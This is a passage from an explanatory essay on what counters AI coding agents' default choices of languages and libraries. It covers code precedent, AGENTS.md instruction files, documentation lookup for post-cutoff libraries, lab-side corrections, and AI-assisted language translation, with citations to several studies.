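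### What works against lock-in

Existing code has the best evidence of any force that works against models' defaults. In *Precedent or Intent?*, agents given projects that already contained six examples of the opposite choice followed the project in 359 of 360 runs. Similarly, *code_transformed* found that GPT-4.1's Python programs had an average similarity of 0.50 to a human solution when the model revised that solution, and 0.25 when it wrote a program from scratch. So models do not impose their own style everywhere, though following precedent also preserves a project's poor habits. Precedent can't help in new projects, which is where people choose languages and frameworks.

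Developers can fill that gap with instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where they can tell an agent which library to use. An explicit instruction should work much like precedent, but few people will write one for a decision they don't know they are making. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which researchers will tell agents to use an external library without naming one, and record which they choose. They predict that, at most decision points, agents will choose one library more than half the time, and that it will be the same library across two agents and two programming languages. If they are right, a general instruction to reuse existing tools would strengthen the leading ones.

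Agents can also read the documentation for a library released after their training cutoff and use the library correctly, which reduces the disadvantage of new tools. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies how nine coding agents and six AI assistants access documentation sites. But an agent usually looks up a library after somebody has chosen it, so documentation helps agents use new tools more than it leads them to consider those tools, unless they search for options before starting.

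Twist and colleagues cite early evidence, from later work by Twist and Zhang, suggesting that agents in real repositories use a more diverse set of libraries than chatbots do and are disciplined about adding new ones. Twist and colleagues think this could reduce the biases they measured, at least in established projects. The evidence doesn't yet cover projects that agents start from scratch.

Labs could correct the defaults. They know which libraries have appeared since the last cutoff, and could generate and test examples that use them, as they already do for programming exercises. They could also reward a model for choosing the tool that suits the task. These corrections would reach many developers at once, but they would give a few companies a great deal of influence over which tools succeed.

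Switching languages may also be getting easier. Much of the harm from a poor early choice comes from the work of undoing it, and models can translate a program from one language to another and use its existing tests to check the result. GitHub counted nearly 3,000 active developers in COBOL, a business language from 1959, and thinks many of them are using AI to create tutorials on modernizing old systems. If translation becomes easy enough, a team could start in Python because the model defaults to it, then move to Rust when speed begins to matter. The first choice would be less binding, but somebody would still have to notice that another language suits the project better.
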